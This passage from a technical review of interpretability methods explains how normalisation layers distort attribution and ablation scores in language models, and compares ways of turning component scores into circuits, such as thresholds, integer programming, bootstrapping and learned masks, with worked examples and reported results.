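where S is the scale on the clean run. For IOI, d is the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John". The method needs only one forward pass, and the components' scores add up to the logit, apart from a constant. It ignores everything a unit does through later components, so a head that only changes where later heads attend can score close to zero.

Even for the direct route to the logits, the frozen scale makes the score approximate. Computing the exact direct effect requires subtracting c from the final stream, normalising again and computing the new logit. Baroni and colleagues compared the approximate and exact effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. On average, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. This error is large, but it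 doesn't measure how often the ranking is wrong, because the heads would still be in the correct order if every score were too high by the same factor.

To show that the division by σ causes the gap, the researchers replaced σ with a fixed number in one normalisation layer at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The resulting GPT-2 models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Direct logit attribution was exact in these models, as it must be when the scale is constant. In a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact, the average gap was 58%.

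Removing LayerNorm left the errors in attribution patching about the same when Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each layer on 480 IOI prompts, a setting in which the method is known to work badly. They had expected an improvement, because the gradient through LayerNorm vanishes when a patch changes only the length of the stream. The result suggests that attention and the MLP blocks cause most of the error. But the test covered only patches to the whole stream, so normalisation may account for more of the error when researchers patch a single head.

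#### Units that act through the scale

Some units, like the (0, 3) part in the example, affect the output mainly by changing the length of the stream. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP block, add large vectors to the stream, but these raise or lower all the logits about equally. A uniform shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, so direct logit attribution gives these neurons almost no importance. But normalisation divides a longer stream by a larger number, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident.

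Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their means. This made the model's predictions worse, but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Freezing the scale during scoring would therefore discard the main effect of these neurons. This may be acceptable for a circuit that chooses between two names, but not for one that controls the model's confidence.

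### How rescaling hides the effect of an ablation

Ablating a head often changes the logits less than its direct effect would suggest. Backup heads and the final normalisation layer can both cause this. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied both on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

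with the direct effect measured at the clean scale. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Suppose the head is in the last layer and nothing except the final normalisation reads its output. If S is the clean scale and S' is the scale after ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

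The first term is the rescaling of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution. In the three-score example, S/S' is 1.387, the first term is 0.3094 and the second is −0.5547. They add up to −0.2453, the exact drop. The self-repair is 0.155, and all of it comes from the shorter stream.

#### How often the stream gets shorter

Rushing and Nanda measured S/S' for a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M over a million tokens. They looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. A ratio above 1 means normalisation amplified what remained.

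| Ablation | Tokens with S/S' above 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

The order in the table fits the geometry. If a head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, zeroing it always shortens the stream, because nothing replaces the length it added. Replacing it with a resampled output adds back about as much length as it removes, so the stream shrinks mainly when the original output pointed the same way as the rest. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is common on the tokens they selected, where many components promote the same correct answer. Mean outputs probably fall in between because averaging cancels part of their length.

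A small change in scale can have a noticeable effect. If S/S' is 1.02 and one token's logit is 10 higher than another's, rescaling adds 0.2 to the gap. This would be a fifth of the direct effect that Rushing and Nanda consider significant for a head, which is around 1. On IOI, where the average logit difference in GPT-2 small is 3.56, the same ratio would add only 0.07. Measuring the difference between two plausible answers therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

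In Pythia 160M, attention and the MLP block in the same layer read the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Even so, zero-ablating one head in that layer sometimes raised the correct logit on tokens where the head had been helping, so an ablation score would have marked it as harmful in those cases.

#### Normalisation, later neurons and later heads

For heads in other layers, the researchers split self-repair into three parts: changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLP blocks, and a remainder that they attribute to the final LayerNorm. On the selected tokens, the LayerNorm part averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers and models.

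Rushing and Nanda warn against reading much into the exact figure. Direct effects are often close to zero, so dividing by them produces extreme ratios. To average them usefully, they kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each ratio to between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could then mean that rescaling repaired 30% of the effect on every token, or that it more than made up for the loss on three tokens in ten and did nothing on the others. In one place they also describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and total self-repair is 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from rescaling, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

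Much of the compensation in the MLP blocks comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7. Zeroing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for a large share of the compensation on any one token. For one head in Llama 7B, the most important neuron compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

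Self-repair also varies greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia 410M with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship with the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda still expect the most important heads to stand out, but they expect more mistakes among heads close to the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit. They advise researchers either to avoid zero ablation or to freeze LayerNorm while ablating. However, freezing LayerNorm excludes the rescaling that happens when a unit is really removed, so it doesn't measure the full effect of removing the unit.

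#### Later estimates

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether rescaling could explain the apparent backup heads in GPT-2 small. It froze the scale by recording the intact model's normalisation statistics and reusing them after the ablation. Its method distinguished known backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.941 when the scale could change and 0.983 when it was frozen, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Rescaling therefore doesn't create the backup heads, but it does make them harder to find, apparently by inflating the effects of ordinary heads as well.

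*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures rescaling in logits instead of ratios. It studies retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL and splits the repair of the logit difference into weaker suppression by opposing heads, changes in other components, and normalisation. Ablating ten retrieval heads led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. This was about 14% of the repair, the smallest share of the three in this setting.

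The word "repair" may also be misleading for the other sources. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition already exists in the intact model, as with the neuron that subtracts 0.7. On this view, an ablation removes something that other heads were counteracting, and no head has to detect the damage and start compensating for it.

### Features that respond to the length of the stream

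Normalisation also affects activation scores. A sparse autoencoder usually takes the residual stream as input before the model normalises it. Its encoder computes the inner product of a feature's encoder vector w and the stream x, which equals |w| · |x| · cos(w, x). The feature's activation therefore depends partly on the length of x, which the next normalisation layer divides out.

Suppose w has length 1, and two tokens have streams of length 50 and 100 whose cosines with w are 0.6 and 0.4. The inner products are 30 and 40, so the feature activates more strongly on the second token, although the first token's direction matches w better.

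Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace the inner product with

score = e^b · |x|^a · cos(w, x) + bias

where a and b are learned. Setting a = 1 gives an inner product and a = 0 depends only on direction. Ignoring length altogether works badly, because the autoencoder still has to reconstruct x at its full size. In an early test with no learned scale, 97% of the features never activated. When training chose a for layer 18 of Qwen3 8B, the result was about 0.26 for a shared value. With a separate value for each feature, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

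The new autoencoder reconstructed activations as well as the standard one did, but its features matched labelled concepts more closely. A classifier using only the best feature for each concept averaged 0.813 accuracy across eight datasets with the new autoencoder, compared with 0.667 with the standard one. Most of the difference came from features that the standard autoencoder had not learned. About 55,800 of the standard autoencoder's 64,450 active features had no match in the new dictionary, and 86% of those features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest residual stream vectors.

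#### Limits of the argument

Normalisation removes the residual stream's length from each layer's input, but that length can still affect how far later components turn the stream. For example, RMSNorm gives the same output for the streams (4, 3) and (8, 6). If a component then adds (−4, 0) to each stream, they become (0, 3) and (4, 6), which point in different directions because the longer stream turned less.

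Naihin and Stambler found that direction mattered more than length, but the size of the difference depended on the test. At layer 18, swapping the directions of two random tokens disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. But random tokens may have similar lengths, in which case swapping lengths would be a small change. When they instead multiplied the length by factors from 0.5 to 5, a random change of direction had only 3.5 times as much effect. The ratio was 2.2 at layer 9 and 11.6 at layer 27, where fewer layers remain for length to influence. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) also found that changes of length damage predictions in Pythia models. A repair at the LayerNorm layers recovered 29.9% of this damage, compared with 13.7% of the damage from changes of direction.

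In the experiment most relevant to importance scores, Naihin and Stambler removed feature directions from the stream, measured the effect on predictions, and checked which score tracked that effect better across tokens. Cosine did better for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. When they compared only tokens with streams of similar length, cosine did better for only 40% to 70% of features, where 50% would be chance. Its advantage therefore comes largely from comparisons between tokens whose streams differ greatly in length.

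The new score also did worse on sentiment, and it lost its advantage in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm lets some information about length through because it subtracts the mean. Mean subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the stream leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged too. They haven't yet tested whether the new features make better circuits.

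### Ranking features from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that normalisation hardly changes feature rankings. They score features without running the model on any text. To see how a feature might influence attention, they pass its decoder vector through the next layer's normalisation and then through a head's query or key matrix. The match between one feature's query q_i and another's key k_j is

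score = (q_i · k_j)/√(size of the head)

In the model, the normalisation layer divides by the scale of the whole stream. Liu and Deng instead normalise each decoder vector as if it were the only thing in the stream. To check this shortcut, they repeated the calculation without normalisation for 128 heads in Gemma 2 9B. The average rank correlation between the two versions ranged across layers from 0.902 to 0.985 for queries and from 0.876 to 0.980 for keys.

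This test compares two approximations, neither of which uses the actual scale of the stream. Liu and Deng left that scale out because measuring it would require running the model on text. Normalising features separately only removes differences in the lengths of their decoder vectors, so the more similar those lengths are, the less the ranking can change.

Liu and Deng also ran interventions, which support the weight-based scores but don't establish how accurate they are. They zeroed features that they had identified from the weights as focusing a head's attention on a few targets. The median effect on the attention pattern was 43 to 2,161 times that of zeroing a comparison feature with a decoder vector of similar length. But the vector a feature adds also depends on its activation. They tested each selected feature where it was most active, while the comparison feature only had to be active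 there, so part of the gap may come from removing a larger vector.

### Reconciling the two results

The findings of Naihin and Stambler and of Liu and Deng are compatible because they concern different comparisons. On a single token, the model divides every feature's contribution by the same scale, so with the scale frozen, normalisation can't change the order of the features. The scale varies between tokens, so a feature that fires mainly when the residual stream has a large norm can have a high average activation but a small average contribution after normalisation. Liu and Deng's scores don't depend on tokens, so they can't reflect this difference. A ranking can also be stable within a dictionary that lacks important features, and these omissions are the main fault Naihin and Stambler find with standard autoencoders.

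To test this explanation, researchers could train both kinds of autoencoder on the same layer and run them on the same text. They would score each active feature by its contribution at the stream's actual scale, then compare that ranking with Liu and Deng's and with the exact effects of ablation. If the rankings agreed on single tokens but diverged after averaging, dividing each activation by the scale of its stream before averaging might be enough to correct the scores. If standard features still made worse circuits after this correction, the problem would be in the dictionary, and changing the score could not fix it.

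## Turning scores into a circuit

Two researchers with identical scores can report different circuits because they may cut the ranking at different points, treat negative scores differently, or combine prompts differently.

### Where to cut the ranking

This example uses five units from the IOI circuit, with invented scores. Each score is how much removing the unit lowers the logit difference. For simplicity, we assume the effects add up, so the logit difference is 3 for the full model and 0 for an empty circuit.

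| Unit | Score |
|---|---|
| Name mover | 2.0 |
| S-inhibition head | 1.2 |
| Negative name mover | −0.9 |
| MLP block | 0.5 |
| Duplicate token head | 0.2 |

A fixed threshold keeps every unit whose score is large enough. With a threshold of 1, the circuit has two heads, one that turns attention away from "John" and one that copies "Mary". Lowering the threshold to 0.4 and ignoring the scores' signs adds an MLP block and a head that works against the right answer. The head that detects the repeated name is included only at a threshold of 0.2 or less, so the first two circuits can't explain how the model identifies the name to avoid.

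A suitable threshold also depends on the units of the metric. A cut-off of 0.4 may be sensible for logits but would be very strict for probabilities. The threshold in ACDC, which limits the rise in KL divergence, has no natural value, so Conmy and colleagues ran the algorithm with a range of thresholds. A relative threshold avoids part of the problem. For their Dallas example, Arora and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits, which scales with the model's output.

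Keeping the top k units fixes the size of the circuit instead. This makes methods easy to compare, but the right k is usually unknown. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, each method must therefore supply nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model.

Another option is to search for the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, did this for ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. The model's task was to predict a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice. They ranked heads and MLP blocks by absolute score, tested circuits of increasing size in steps of 100 components, and then used binary search to find where faithfulness crossed 85%. The circuits needed about 14% of the components when the two segments were identical and about 17% when they differed slightly.

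Binary search assumes that faithfulness rises with circuit size, which isn't always true. The next table gives the faithfulness of circuits made from the five units above.

| Units kept | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With either ranking, two units are enough for 85% faithfulness. But a binary search over the absolute ranking would start with three units, find a faithfulness of 0.77, and then test only larger circuits. It would return four units, twice as many as necessary. Testing a coarse series of sizes first, as Pomerants and colleagues did, makes such a dip easier to notice.

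### Keeping the circuit connected

When the units are edges, the highest-scoring ones may not form a working circuit. An edge into a head is useless if the circuit contains no edge out of that head. Hanna and colleagues found that taking the top n edges often leaves nodes with no inputs or no outputs. Removing these nodes afterwards makes the circuit smaller than intended.

They instead use a greedy algorithm that starts from the output and considers only edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit. It adds the edge with the highest score, which brings in a new node and makes that node's incoming edges available. It repeats this until the circuit is large enough. Every edge it adds therefore has a route to the output.

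The greedy algorithm can miss a valuable edge that lies behind a weak one. Suppose a circuit is limited to two edges, and two routes lead from the input to the output. On the route through P, the edge into P scores 0.4 and the edge out of it scores 0.5. On the route through Q, the edge into Q scores 2.0 and the edge out of it scores only 0.1. (An edge into Q can outscore the edge out of it if Q's other inputs have the opposite effect.) The algorithm takes the 0.5 edge and then the 0.4 edge, totalling 0.9. It never reaches the 2.0 edge, although the route through Q totals 2.1.

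Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replace this procedure with integer linear programming, which considers all the edges at once. Each edge e has a variable x_e that is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. The program chooses these values to maximise

sum over edges e of score(e) · x_e

subject to a limit of k edges and the condition that every node between the input and the output has at least one edge in and one edge out. In the example, it would choose the route through Q.

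### Helpful units and harmful ones

In the table of five units, ranking by signed score puts the negative name mover last, so circuits of two to four units do the task better than the model. Ranking by absolute score puts it third, and the circuit then behaves more like the model once it is large enough. Signed scores are better for finding the units that make a behaviour possible, and absolute scores are better for describing everything that affects it.

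Mueller and colleagues' benchmark ranks edges by signed score when the goal is the highest possible faithfulness, and by absolute score when the goal is a faithfulness close to 1.

Selecting by absolute score can include too many harmful units when the circuit is small, as the drop from 1.07 to 0.77 illustrates. Nikankin and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the remaining places by absolute score. If the share were 60% and the circuit had 100 edges, at least 60 would have positive scores. In the five-unit example, reserving three of the four places for helpful units would include both the MLP block and the negative name mover, and faithfulness would be 0.93.

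### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually combine scores from many prompts before making any of these choices. As with single ablations, averaging signed scores lets opposite effects cancel, while averaging absolute values doesn't.

But taking absolute values before averaging makes noise look like importance. Suppose an edge has no real effect, but its estimated score varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its average signed score over 100 prompts will typically be about 0.1 in size, and will keep shrinking with more prompts. Its average absolute score will be about 0.8 however many prompts there are, so it would outrank an edge with a steady effect of 0.5.

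Gradient scores are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and measured how much each edge's effect varied between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for the exact effects, but often larger than the mean for EAP's estimates of them.

An average can also mix prompts that the model handles differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. If the groups were equally common, an edge that scored 0.6 in one and 0 in the other would average 0.3. It would rank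 below an edge that scored 0.4 everywhere, even though the first edge mattered more for half the prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since the task can be phrased in countless ways. A more modest goal is to score each template separately and report which edges recur across templates.

### Averaging over positions

Most automatic methods also sum an edge's scores across token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that opposite effects at different positions then cancel, and that an edge with many small effects can outrank one with a single large effect.

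They measured both problems with EAP scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. To detect cancellation, they compared a ranking that summed absolute scores over positions with one that summed signed scores first. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, whereas rankings made with the same rule from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%. To detect the second problem, they compared summing absolute scores with taking each edge's largest absolute score at any position, and the top 1% differed by 17.5%. These figures show how much the choice of rule changes the top edges, but not which ranking is most accurate.

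Position-aware edge attribution patching scores the same edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions. For these, it recomputes the attention head's output before applying the gradient, much as AtP* does.

Scores are hard to average over prompts of different lengths, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. For example, the subject span contains "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and could contain the two words "Black Plague" in another prompt. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and then averages over prompts. Opposite effects can still cancel within a span, but no longer across the whole prompt.

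On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. An ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position, which explains much of the difference. The method also needed far fewer edges on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias.

Writing a schema takes work, so the researchers had a language model do it. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas written by people, if the model also received a list of the tokens with the largest gradient scores. Without the list, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the better schemas separated the last two, which determine the answer. A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, which excludes many natural datasets.

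### How stable the selection is

A small error in a score matters little unless it moves the unit across the cut-off. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the typical error to 10% of the mean. Still, hundreds of edges may have scores within 10% of the cut-off, and any of them could enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

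Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences for EAP-IG. They bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and extracted a circuit from each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. For two circuits of equal size, that means about 72% of the edges in one also appear in the other.

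They suggest an average of at least 0.8, over 100 or more resampled datasets, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.799 and apparently changed the circuits less than resampling did. But the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, so the two averages don't cover the same tasks. Wu and colleagues found much lower overlap between templates, but they measured it on circuits for single prompts, which vary more than circuits for whole datasets.

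Many of the circuits in this study also reproduced the model's answers poorly. Across the resampled datasets, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 44% of prompts. For IOI in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, seven versions of the method found circuits of only 3 to 12 edges, whose answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. The instability of such circuits is therefore only weak evidence that faithful circuits are unstable too.

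The results for Greater-Than in the same model are more worrying. Six of the seven versions disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One was identical to the median circuit of the set, but the others had Jaccard indices of only 0.09 to 0.57 with it. The versions differed in how they estimated the gradient, whether they summed scores or took the median, and which replacement values they used. Equally faithful circuits can therefore be very different, and the choice between them depends on settings that papers often mention only briefly.

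#### Reducing the variation

Wu and colleagues propose a more stable score called CEAP. For each edge, it multiplies the gradient at each step along the path by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the results. EAP-IG instead multiplies the edge's total change in activation by the average gradient.

The two methods differ when the activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and CEAP gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. CEAP's score is correct in this case because the metric changes only while the gradient is 2. In tests with four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

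Other methods keep only units that recur across repeated searches. Pomerants and colleagues ran their search on five samples of proteins and kept components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. In ESM-3, this kept 149 of the 180 heads and 45 of the 47 MLP blocks that appeared in any circuit, but only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly repeats discovery on 1,000 random subsets of the data for image classifiers, and includes a unit only if its probability of selection passes a threshold. The number of units can vary, so the method doesn't have to include borderline units to reach a fixed size.

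Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping to remove edges whose sign is unstable. Of the edges with non-negligible scores for IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% were positive in some of ten samples and negative in others. The researchers compute each edge's mean score μ and standard deviation σ over τ resampled datasets and form the interval

μ ± 1.96 · σ/√τ

They keep the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold on one side of zero.

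This test is more lenient than it looks. The scores from resampled datasets are already averages over prompts, so σ itself estimates the uncertainty in the edge's score. Dividing by √τ narrows the interval with each added resample, even though resampling adds no new data. With the ten resamples that Nikankin and colleagues use, the interval is about a third of the usual width, so some edges with an uncertain sign will pass.

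#### What each change gained

Nikankin and colleagues tested their three changes on EAP-IG scores. The table gives the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower values are better. The colour questions are about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and the science questions are at grade-school level. Both are multiple choice.

| Model and task | Greedy | Integer program | Fixed positive share | Bootstrapping |
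|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, colour questions | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma 2 2B, colour questions | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2 2B, science questions | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

The integer program and the fixed share each helped in three of the six cases. Bootstrapping helped in two but made the results much worse in both Qwen cases, perhaps because it removed edges that the circuit needed. When the goal was the highest possible faithfulness, bootstrapping raised the score in all six cases, by 1% to 16%.

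These results come from the data that the researchers used to choose their settings, including a separate positive share for each model and task. On new data, the integer program with a fixed share came closer to 1 than the greedy algorithm in four of six cases, mostly by small amounts. When the goal was the highest possible faithfulness, the integer program with bootstrapping also did better in four of six cases.

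The integer program was far better than the greedy algorithm at maximising the total score, but this hardly improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate. Even exact scores might not have helped much, because the effect of a set of edges can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The program also slows down as the number of edges grows, so it is hard to recommend for large models.

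### Pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph for a single prompt can have thousands of nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues prune it by cumulative influence. They first take the absolute value of every edge weight, then scale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. For example, incoming weights of 3, −2 and 1 become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

A node can influence the output along many paths. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output logits. If A is the matrix of shares, the sums for every pair of nodes are

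B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops. The researchers weight each output token by its probability, sort the nodes by influence, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total. They then score the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for 98%.

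Suppose five nodes have 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the influence. The 80% rule keeps the first three. If the first node had 85%, the rule would keep only that node. The size of the graph therefore depends on how concentrated the influence is, unlike with a fixed k.

Keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean that the remaining nodes reproduce 80% of the behaviour. If a feature receives 3 from one source and −3 from another, each source gets a share of 0.5, although together they contribute nothing. Ignoring the signs in this way makes pruning less likely to hide two strong effects that cancel. But dividing by the total discards the overall size of the inputs, so two sources that contribute 0.01 each also get 0.5.

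### Learning which units to keep

All the methods so far score units first and then choose among them. Learned masks choose the whole set together, so they can account for interactions like those in the maximum and minimum examples, where removing one unit at a time gives misleading results.

#### The training objective

A mask gives each unit i a gate z_i, which is 1 if the circuit includes the unit and 0 if it doesn't. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates to minimise

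D(model ‖ circuit) + λ · (number of units kept)

The first term is usually the KL divergence between the predictions of the model and the circuit. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

Matching the model isn't the only possible goal. *S^3martCirc* (2026) combines KL divergence with a second term that rewards the right answer:

α · D(model ‖ circuit) − (1 − α) · log(probability of the right answer)

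A low α favors masks that drop harmful units such as negative name movers, much as ranking by signed score does.

The difficulty is that gates of 0 and 1 have no gradient, and GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges have far too many subsets to try. Training therefore uses continuous gates that blend the unit's clean activation a with its replacement a':

blended activation = z · a + (1 − z) · a'

If a is 6 and a' is 4, a gate of 0.25 gives 4.5. At the end, researchers round each gate to 0 or 1, which can break the circuit. A gate of 0.1 still lets through a tenth of the difference between the two prompts, and later layers may depend on that signal, which rounding to 0 removes.

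The usual remedy is to make the gates random during training. *Subnetwork probing*, an earlier method that masks individual weights, does this with a distribution called hard concrete, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains. For each gate, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β)

z = 1.2s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

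where σ is the sigmoid function, θ is the parameter that training adjusts and β controls how sharply the values divide. Any s below about 0.08 gives a gate of exactly 0, and any s above about 0.92 gives exactly 1. The circuit therefore has to work with many gates fully open or closed, as they will be after rounding.

#### Edge Pruning

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues apply these gates to edges. They set a target for the share of edges to remove and raise it gradually during training. They also use a second set of gates that can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once, because they had trouble reaching small circuits when training with edge gates alone.

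The table compares their method with ACDC and EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. Every circuit keeps about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit at this size. Its running time hardly grows with dataset size because the number of training steps is fixed. Its advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single sentence template. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG, which usually finds more faithful circuits than EAP.

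The method scales to larger models but needs a lot of memory. Each component can receive a different mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, so the model has to store every earlier output separately instead of one running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs for a CodeLlama model with 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. When the prompt gave instructions for evaluating expressions such as "not False and True", they found a circuit of 1,041 edges with an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit and the model differ more than these accuracies suggest, because they gave different answers on 10% of the prompts.

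#### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson estimate the probability θ that each edge belongs in the circuit. On each training prompt, most gates are fully open or closed, and only a few take values in between. With w = θ(1 − θ), the gate is

- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability w
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

For θ = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.16, 0.72 and 0.12. The method raises or lowers θ using the gradient only from prompts on which the gate is between 0 and 1. Once θ is close to 0 or 1, the gate rarely takes an intermediate value, so training concentrates on edges whose θ is still far from both.

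On IOI in GPT-2 small, this method found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. At every size, the method did better than ACDC, EAP and hard concrete gates on both IOI and Greater-Than. It can also learn the constants for optimal ablation at the same time as the mask. ACDC can't do this, because the best constants change whenever the circuit changes.

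#### IBCircuit and masks for neurons

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the counterfactual activation with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the unit's normal activations. A gate close to 1 leaves the activation almost intact, while a gate close to 0 turns it into noise. The training objective penalises an estimate of how much information the gates let through, instead of the number of units. Using noise removes the need to write counterfactual prompts for training, though the researchers still used them to test the circuits.

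For attention heads, IBCircuit recovered the known IOI circuit better than ACDC did, but ACDC was better on Greater-Than, especially for small circuits. Bian and colleagues suspect that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many correct answers. For edges, IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP on both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, it was about as good as EAP-IG.

Masks can also select smaller units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Learned masks found much smaller circuits in these models than gradient scores did, at every level of loss tested. After training a mask, the researchers search for the number of units to keep that exactly meets the target loss. The method has so many settings that they retune it for each combination of model and task.

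### Does the model use the circuit that the mask finds?

Mask optimization can select any subset that gives the right output, including one that works differently from the model. Suppose three units contribute 1, 1 and −1 to the metric, for a total of 1. A circuit containing only the first unit matches this total exactly and is as small as possible, so the optimization would select it, even though the model's output depends on all three units. Scoring the units by removing them one at a time would at least give all three scores of equal size.

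Testing on new prompts wouldn't expose this error, because the circuit is right on every prompt. Removing the chosen unit from the model wouldn't expose it either, because the metric would fall to 0 and the unit would look essential. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly faithful circuit can still misrepresent the model's computation.

Li and Janson's results suggest that masks also exploit the replacement values. With the usual kinds of ablation, their optimised circuits for IOI had fewer edges and 84% to 85% less loss than Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit. With optimal ablation, which does less damage to the model, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from choosing edges that work well despite the damage but may matter less in the intact model.

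However, when Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered both circuits perfectly. A compiled model probably contains fewer backup units and opposing heads than a trained one, though, so there are fewer wrong circuits that the mask could select.

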